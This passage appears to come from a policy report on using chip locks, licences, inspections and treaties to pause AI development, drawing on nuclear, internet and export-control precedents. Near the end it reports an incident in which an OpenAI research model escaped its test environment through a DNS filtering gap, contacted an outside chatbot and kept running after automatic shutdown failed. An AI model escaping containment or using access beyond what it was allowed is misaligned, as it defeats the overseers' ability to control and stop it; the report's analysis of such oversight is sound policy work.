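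A grace period helps with short failures. If chips halt only after two missed weeks in a row, the all-three rule's figure falls from 79% to about 4%, assuming a failure in one week doesn't make one in the next week more likely. Real outages can last more than a week, so the true figure would be higher. The grace period also delays a deliberate pause by a week.

A grace period doesn't help when a signer refuses on purpose. A government that asks for a veto might want the power to stop any large AI data centre from running, which the all-three rule provides. Or it might want to be sure that rivals can't switch off its own data centres, which only the any-one rule guarantees. Under the any-two rule, no single state can cause or prevent a pause.

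The published proposals differ on how many parties it should take to cause a pause. Buterin lets any one body cause it. Aarne and Petrie, writing about licences for individual chips, suggest accepting a signature from any one of a set of major states, so that nobody loses the use of their chips unless all those states agree. Great powers would probably insist on something like the second version. Combining it with Buterin's device-independent licences would produce an odd but perhaps workable pause. Any member could end the pause by signing one message, but that message would free its rivals' chips at the same moment. If the chips also required proof that the signature was public, no member could restart in secret, so ending the pause would bring little advantage.

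Aarne and Petrie would make it harder to change a rule than to extend it. All the major states would have to approve a new rule, and each version would expire after perhaps three months. If talks stalled, a smaller number, such as a majority, could extend the old version. Without that option, a state that had secretly bypassed the lock on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's. But if extensions were too easy, a state could agree to a stricter rule and then quietly extend the old one for a few of its own data centres. One remedy they suggest is to keep each signer's key inside a tamper-proof device that numbers everything it signs, so that it can't approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

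Aarne and Petrie also consider weighted votes. If there are 100 votes and a new rule needs 67, a state must hold 34 to block it alone. They expect large states to negotiate for at least that many, because a coalition could otherwise pass a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly in one country.

### Keys that can't be replaced

A verification key wired into silicon has to stay secure for as long as the chip is useful. Someone who works out a signer's secret key from the public one could forge that signer's licences for every chip. Requiring three signatures protects less than it seems to if all three signers use the same scheme, since one mathematical advance would break all of them. Using different schemes would help, though Petrie noted in 2025 that the quantum-resistant schemes were still under review.

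One older family, hash-based signatures, relies only on hash functions being hard to reverse. The US National Security Agency has recommended it for signing firmware since 2022. Each key can sign a fixed number of messages, and a common size allows 1,024, enough for weekly licences for nearly 20 years. Using any part of the key twice makes signatures easier to forge. This could happen if two backup copies don't share a record of which parts have been used, although backups are Petrie's protection against losing the key.

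Signers also change for political reasons. A chip could carry spare verification keys, or it could accept a new key endorsed by the existing signers and record it in fuses. The internet's domain name system used such an endorsement to replace its master signing key in October 2018, a year later than planned because some operators' software had not picked up the new key. Chips would have to switch before anyone broke the old scheme, because after that a forger could endorse a new key too.

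### How American nuclear inspections became international

Nuclear inspections are the best historical evidence against the entrenchment argument. In the 1950s the United States supplied reactors and fuel to countries that accepted safeguards, which were checks that the supplies weren't being used for weapons. By the end of 1959 it had cooperation agreements with 42 countries, according to *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007), an essay by a South African diplomat who helped draft the IAEA's statute. The United States did the checking at first, and the IAEA later took it over under many of the agreements. Belfield's sequence begins with the IAEA's founding in 1957, but including the earlier bilateral stage makes the nuclear history look more like the stepping-stone argument.

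The handover met a lot of resistance. The agency's board approved its first safeguards agreement, for a small Japanese reactor, in January 1959 over strong objections. Soviet officials compared safeguards to a "spider's web" for trapping developing countries. India distrusted controls on its young nuclear programme, and some West European governments were protecting Euratom, their own regional body. To get general rules through in 1961, the board promised governments at least a week's notice of routine inspections and let them choose the inspectors' routes and escorts. The U.S. government was itself undecided. A committee said at a hearing in the 87th Congress (1961–62) that the country had to decide whether to give the agency a major role or rely mainly on bilateral channels. The Kennedy administration debated whether to coerce reluctant countries or persuade them, and generally preferred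 persuasion.

In 1963 the Soviet Union reversed its position. Fischer attributes this to the easing of tension after the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow's regret at having helped China towards a bomb, and above all fear of West Germany's nuclear programme. The United States then began transferring its inspections to the agency in earnest. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy later noted that the United States and six other countries had amended their agreements in a single year so that the agency could take over the inspections.

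Several conditions helped. An agency already existed, with a common set of rules from 1961. Buyers wanted American technology, and Fischer says India and its supporters gave way only when it was clear that they could not get it without safeguards. The Soviet Union, the main rival, came to want inspections for its own reasons. The United States gave up very little, because the inspections were of other countries. It later offered to open some of its own plants to inspection, but kept the right to withdraw any that became relevant to national security.

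The diplomats who set up the system saw it as a temporary measure until a disarmament agreement, but it grew into the inspection regime of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So an early step can lead to something useful that nobody planned. Because of the concessions, however, the treaty's inspectors could normally visit only agreed points in plants that governments had declared, and they missed a large Iraqi weapons programme that was discovered in 1991.

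### The internet's master key

The US Commerce Department once had to approve every change to the internet's root zone, the master list of who runs each top-level domain, such as .com or .de. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, managed the list under a contract with the department. The department announced in March 2014 that it would give up its role, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016.

The US government had promised since 1998 to hand the system over to private management. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance made the delay more awkward, and that October the heads of the main internet bodies called for a faster handover. Some governments would have preferred a United Nations agency, but the department ruled out any successor led by governments. Control therefore passed to ICANN, in which companies, engineers and civil society take part and governments have an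 advisory role. Senator Ted Cruz and others objected that the United States was giving away the internet, and four states sued, but a federal judge refused to stop the handover.

The root also has a secret signing key, which software around the world uses to check that domain records are genuine. Four times a year, ICANN staff and volunteers meet in Virginia or California to use it, and viewers can watch online. Seven volunteers from various countries hold credentials for each site, and at least three must take part. The ceremonies began with foreign volunteers in 2010, six years before the US Commerce Department's oversight ended.

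ICANN's key ceremonies have continued through disruptions that a chip-licensing body would also face. In February 2020, a jammed safe delayed one by a few days. That April, with travel shut down, several volunteers sent in the keys to their deposit boxes and took part remotely, and ICANN prepared signatures for nine months instead of the usual three. A chip-licensing body that signed licences that far ahead would lose the ability to pause chips quickly.

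The precedent is weaker on control than on procedure. Both sites are in the United States and ICANN is subject to American law, so the foreign volunteers make a secret signing difficult but could not stop a government that seized the equipment. By 2016 the Commerce Department's approval of changes was also mostly clerical, so Washington was handing an organization it was comfortable with a power it hardly used.

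### Controls that stayed with one side

Western controls on exports to the Soviet bloc lasted 44 years and never passed to a neutral body. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a Coordinating Committee, known as CoCom, to agree on which goods to withhold. Any member could veto an exception, but each government issued its own licences. Control that began largely with the United States therefore spread only to its allies, since including the Soviet Union, the target, would have defeated the purpose.

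CoCom closed in March 1994, after its main adversary, the Soviet Union, had dissolved. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it two years later, included Russia, but members could no longer veto one another's sales. Belfield names CoCom among the models for a chip agreement, and of those models it may be the closest to the present controls.

The US military, by contrast, has never shared control of the Global Positioning System's satellites, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. The European Union and China built their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, partly to avoid depending on one that a foreign military could degrade. Huawei already makes AI chips in competition with US companies, which gives some support to the view that AI chips could follow the same course.

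### Which of these AI chips resemble

Location checks have a lot in common with nuclear safeguards. Buyers accept them to get a product they want, and the United States would lose little if an international body ran the landmark servers and shared the results. It might even gain, because a buyer in Malaysia could find a neutral inspector easier to explain at home. But in the 1960s the United States could transfer its nuclear inspections to an international agency, and no equivalent agency yet exists for chips.

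The purpose of the tracking is a more serious obstacle. American officials want to keep chips out of China, much as CoCom wanted to keep machine tools out of the Soviet Union, and they are unlikely to give Beijing a vote on how the tracking is run. Moscow and Washington could share nuclear inspections because both feared weapons in third countries. China might likewise come to fear powerful AI in the hands of terrorists or unstable neighbours, which would give it a reason to support tracking, but only tracking that didn't treat China as the main suspect.

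Suppliers also can't rely on buyers' dependence as much as they could with nuclear reactors. Few countries could build a reactor in 1960, so buyers had little choice. Belfield thinks an agreement on AI chips could work with only a few countries taking part, because the chip supply chain is so concentrated. But China already makes its own AI chips, and a foreign verification key would have to be added in its factories.

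A pause would require the United States to accept outside control over its own chips, which none of these transfers involved. The United States let others inspect third countries' reactors and let ICANN run an address list, but neither arrangement gave anyone the power to shut down an American military facility. *The Open-Weight Paradox* treats the question of why leading AI nations would accept verification in their own chips as the most immediate objection to chip governance in general. History reasonably supports the idea that chip tracking could become international, but it gives almost no support to the idea that Washington would hand over a switch that also works on American chips, except perhaps after a frightening accident.

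Chips can also be harder to hand to a new inspector than the reactors in these precedents. IAEA inspectors could replace American ones at a Japanese reactor without any change to the reactor, but a chip that accepts firmware from only one company doesn't allow such a switch. Chipmakers could keep the option open by leaving room for several verification keys in the permanent start-up program of their next designs. The keys would take up a few thousand bits. The Chip Security Act's June 2026 text would not require this room, and nobody can add it to a chip after manufacture.

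## Whether the steps would come in time, and what could enforce a pause without them

The strongest locks have to go into a chip before it leaves the factory, so a pause that relies on them has to wait until chipmakers have designed them and the new chips outnumber the old ones. Inspectors with access to data centres could act much sooner, but they need an agreement to let them in. The crudest method, cutting the power, needs no new technology.

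### When most chips could have a lock

CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covered only the development of robust controls. Ansari notes that CNAS allowed another four years for enough chips with those controls to spread. He warns that the two stages together could take about as long as chipmaking is likely to stay concentrated in a few firms, so a slow start could miss the period when a rule on those firms would cover most of the world.

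The Chip Security Act would do little to speed this up. If the president signed it at the end of 2026, the first study of stronger mechanisms would be due by the end of 2028, and any requirement based on that study by the end of 2030. Commerce would not have to choose a lock. It could move faster, but chipmakers have little reason to build a lock before they know whether anyone will require it.

The wait after the first locked chip ships is easy to estimate. Suppose that from some date every new AI chip in the world has a lock and no old chip does. If the world's stock of AI computing power multiplies by g each year and nobody retires a chip, the old chips make up a fraction g^(−n) of the stock after n years. The covered share is the rest:

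covered share = 1 − g^(−n)

If the stock of AI compute doubles every year and every new chip is covered, half of the stock is covered after one year, three quarters after two and seven eighths after three. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI compute had been growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth at that rate would shorten the wait considerably.

| Growth of the stock each year | Years to cover 90% | Years to cover 99% |
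|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 2 times | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3.3 times | 1.9 | 3.9 |

Adding these waits to the development times gives rough dates for 90% coverage, which is the least that Buterin's plan needs:

| Assumption | First locked chips | 90% covered if growth stays at 3.3 times | 90% covered if growth slows to 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers start now and need 18 months | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Late 2031 |
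| Chipmakers start now and need four years | End of 2030 | Late 2032 | Spring 2034 |
| Chipmakers wait for the first study, then need four years | End of 2032 | Late 2034 | Spring 2036 |

All of these dates are based on the optimistic assumption that every new chip has the lock, whoever made it and wherever its buyer is.

Faster growth brings the dates forward, but it doesn't reduce the amount of compute without locks. At any growth rate, 90% coverage arrives when the world has ten times as much AI compute as it had on the day the first locked chip shipped. The uncovered tenth is the compute that existed on that day. By Epoch AI's figures, the world had very roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a pause that began with today's chips unlocked would leave at least that much running.

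This matters if a modest number of chips is enough to do harm. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. At the speeds they estimate, 100,000 H100s working together would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those 100,000 chips are less than half a percent of the 22 million.

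The retirement of old chips should help, since AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. But an owner who expected a pause would have a good reason to keep them, because they would be the only chips that still ran without permission.

A firmware licence avoids most of this wait because it can be added to chips that owners already have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that designing and introducing it would take one to three years, well above the six months Petrie guessed for engineering a sturdy version. It also considers such a licence very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state, and suggests compensating with security cameras in the data centre. Letting in cameras means accepting inspection, so this version of the lock depends on an agreement too.

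### How much of the world's compute export law can reach

Export rules don't cover chips that stay in the United States. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on large AI clusters, about 75% of the computing power was in the United States and about 15% in China. The data covered only a fraction of the world's AI computing power, so the true American share could be quite different.

If the American share is u, a lock on exported chips can cover at most

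(1 − u) × (1 − g^(−n))

of the world's compute. With u at 75% and growth of 3.3 times a year, that comes to 23% after two years, and it can never exceed 25%. Switching off every one of those chips would leave three quarters of the world's AI compute running, nearly all of it in the country that wrote the rule. Even if the true American share is only half, the limit is 50%. A 90% cut under export law alone would need the American share to fall to a tenth.

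Chinese-made chips lower the limit further, because American law can't require a lock in a chip that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes. Even if Nvidia chose to put the same lock in everything it sells, much of the world's AI compute would be left out. Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's share at a little over 60%, with chips designed by Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. A 90% pause would need locks in those companies' chips as well, and many of those chips never leave their designers' data centres.

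### A treaty that starts with the buildings

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty for a pause that could start without locked chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of the 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models.

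The controls on chips work as follows:

1. Within 120 days, each country gathers every cluster bigger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into sites it has declared. Large data centres stay where they are and keep their owners. Small clusters move to a shared site, and their owners use them remotely.
2. Each country submits a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and network links. It updates the register every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chip.
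3. Inspectors monitor the sites continuously, using cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. They can also rerun some of the work that an operator has declared, to check that the declaration was true.
4. If the inspectors can't tell whether chips are doing only permitted work, the owner has to switch them off, and the inspectors confirm that they stay off.
5. Inspectors track new chips from the factory onwards. A factory that they can't monitor has to stop making them.

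A new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate these steps under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The body's director-general could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and either member could veto that approval. Under this plan the chips would run by default, under supervision, whereas Buterin would let any one of three bodies stop the world's AI data centres.

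The draft's schedule is much faster than any plan that depends on new chips. Governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find the rest, which seems inconsistent with the 120 days in the treaty's text. The early dates matter most because most AI chips are in relatively few large buildings. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect them to struggle below 100.

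But the schedule starts only when the treaty takes effect, and the draft concedes that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist. It also assumes that governments will have tracked large clusters beforehand.

Such a treaty is also easy to break openly. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but a government that has decided to race could expel the inspectors and start training the same day. The other members would know at once, but they would have to respond with sanctions or force before the run finished. Scher and colleagues mention several remedies that they leave out of the withdrawal terms. Each side could install kill switches in the other's clusters, or new chips could need approval from several countries to keep working. Members could also move key AI infrastructure to third countries, which could seize or destroy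 it if its owner withdrew. A periodic licence would be most useful here, because the defector would have to defeat the lock before its last licence ran out, which could give the others days or months to respond.

Research could also undo a cut in compute. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year as algorithms improve. At that pace, a 90% cut would lose its effect after about two years, and a 99% cut after about four. Progress would probably slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, but Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on that, so they would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. Buterin's plan has no such ban, but it aims for a delay of only a year or two, which is roughly how long a 90% cut would last at that pace.

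### What inspectors could use

*Mechanisms to Verify* rates dozens of ways to check such an agreement. Aaron Scher is an author of both it and the draft treaty, so the ratings are not an independent check on the treaty. "High" means that people basically know how to do it, and "medium" means that it takes some innovation, but no more than 200 experts could manage in a year. The times cover both design and introduction, and they assume a political effort like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Mechanisms to Verify* expresses low confidence in most of these estimates.

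| Mechanism | Feasibility | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of who owns each chip and where it is | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite search for data centres | High | Under 1 year |
| Network limits that prevent large training runs | High | 1–2 years |
| Ping-based location checks | High | 2–4 years |
| Firmware licences on current chips | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Chips that destroy themselves when someone tampers | Medium | 1–5 years |
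| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Medium | 2–5 years |

Methods that need only access to buildings and records are generally the quickest to develop, and those that must resist an owner's attempts to defeat them are the slowest. Ansari similarly judged in 2026 that the mechanisms a treaty needs most were the least mature. Export enforcement has probably shortened one of the estimates already, since Nvidia's location software is in use. That software would have to resist deliberate deception by a state before a treaty could rely on it.

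The simplest option is to unplug the data centre from its main and backup power. Inspectors could confirm this from outside with electricity readings, knowledge of any generators on site and perhaps thermal imaging, without seeing anybody's code. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, so its owner could hardly keep it running unnoticed on a few diesel generators. Unplugging the building would also shut down everything else in it. The draft treaty asks countries to keep AI chips apart from other computers, because mixing them could make it harder to verify what the chips are doing, and this separation would also reduce the disruption. An operator could instead unplug only the AI servers and stack the chips on a table in view of a camera.

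Limits on the network between chips are less drastic. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model can answer questions on a small group of chips that sends out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore require operators to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The hospital's diagnostic model would keep working, but the large training run would become impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify* rates this as one of the most promising methods because it uses existing network equipment, with cameras to catch rewiring. The limits would hamper models that produce images or video, and they might stop working if developers learned to train large models over slow connections.

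Both methods are easier to reverse than a good lock, but they work on chips that already exist, including Google's and Huawei's. They also apply equally to data centres in Texas and Shenzhen, unlike export-control features.

### How much export records would help

Export enforcement could speed up this route even if it never produced a licence. Scher and colleagues put tracking AI chips among the first things governments could do now to prepare for a treaty. They think engineers could retrofit old chips with secure controls in one to two years "if chips are already being tracked", and cite a CNAS estimate of perhaps four years for producing new chips with such controls. They give no calculation for the one-to-two-year estimate, but engineers certainly have to find a chip before they can retrofit it.

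An export register would save the least time at the start of a treaty. Satellites, electricity use and press reports already reveal the largest sites, and most of those are in the United States, which the register would not cover. The register would help more with clusters of a few hundred or a few thousand chips abroad, which are hard to see from above and whose chips may have passed through several resellers. Sales records would be useful for clusters of every size. Manufacturers and server makers already hold them, so a willing government could demand them within weeks.

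Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably moved between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, about the same range as Epoch AI's estimate. A treaty would need to account for those chips, and the obvious starting point would be the serial numbers, seizure records and lists of suspicious resellers that BIS has gathered. Chinese inspectors would want equivalent records for American data centres. Congress could provide them by extending the register to chips sold in the United States. That would probably help a treaty more than any additional feature on exported chips.

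Export controls may also make an agreement easier to verify by keeping chips in fewer countries. *Mechanisms to Verify* points out that this reduces the number of governments that must take part. The benefit shrinks as excluded countries build their own chip factories.

Unlike export enforcement, the preparation that Scher and colleagues describe is mutual. In its early stages, the United States and China both track hardware, then confidentially tell each other where their data centres are and how much computing capacity they have. The United States could offer this without any new chip feature, and China's answer would be better evidence about the prospects for a pause than its reaction to location checks.

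### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI safety but have not agreed to any limits. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, he agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe. Trump later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there.

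They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included it.

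MIRI's staged plan begins roughly with an exchange of information, so the talks are compatible with a later treaty, but they don't cover chip registers, inspections or training limits. Tracking technology also can't change Trump's reason for refusing to slow down, since a president who wants to keep a lead would object to a pause even if he could verify it perfectly.

### OpenAI's pause

A company can pause AI training without a hardware lock. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). On 25 September, it announced a broader halt covering training, evaluation and any use of its most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

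The cause was an incident on 20 September. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

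A weekly chip licence would not have helped, because the run would have ended long before the licence expired. Stopping a single dangerous run requires a switch that works in seconds, and the machines' operators are best placed to build one. In its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said that a central system could now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Hardware locks are better suited to a slower problem, where the operators don't want to stop.

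OpenAI's halt was also more selective than Buterin's would be. ChatGPT and the company's paid service for developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (roughly, "OpenAI again pauses frontier model training," 2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报. A company can stop training without stopping ordinary use because it knows what each of its chips is doing, which a simple lock on the chip can't detect.

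According to OpenAI, the pause was over by 1 October, less than a week after the announcement. The company decided when to stop, what the pause covered and when its new safeguards were good enough to resume. Its customers and rivals had no independent way to check that the training had stopped, and a competitor that carried on would have gained several days. A company can bear a short pause like this alone, but probably not one lasting a year or two.

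Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to recognise this. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September, though agreement might be hard to reach. He also backed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow development so that safeguards could catch up. TechSpot reports that this helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competitors that agree to hold back a product take a legal risk they would not face if a government ordered them all to stop.
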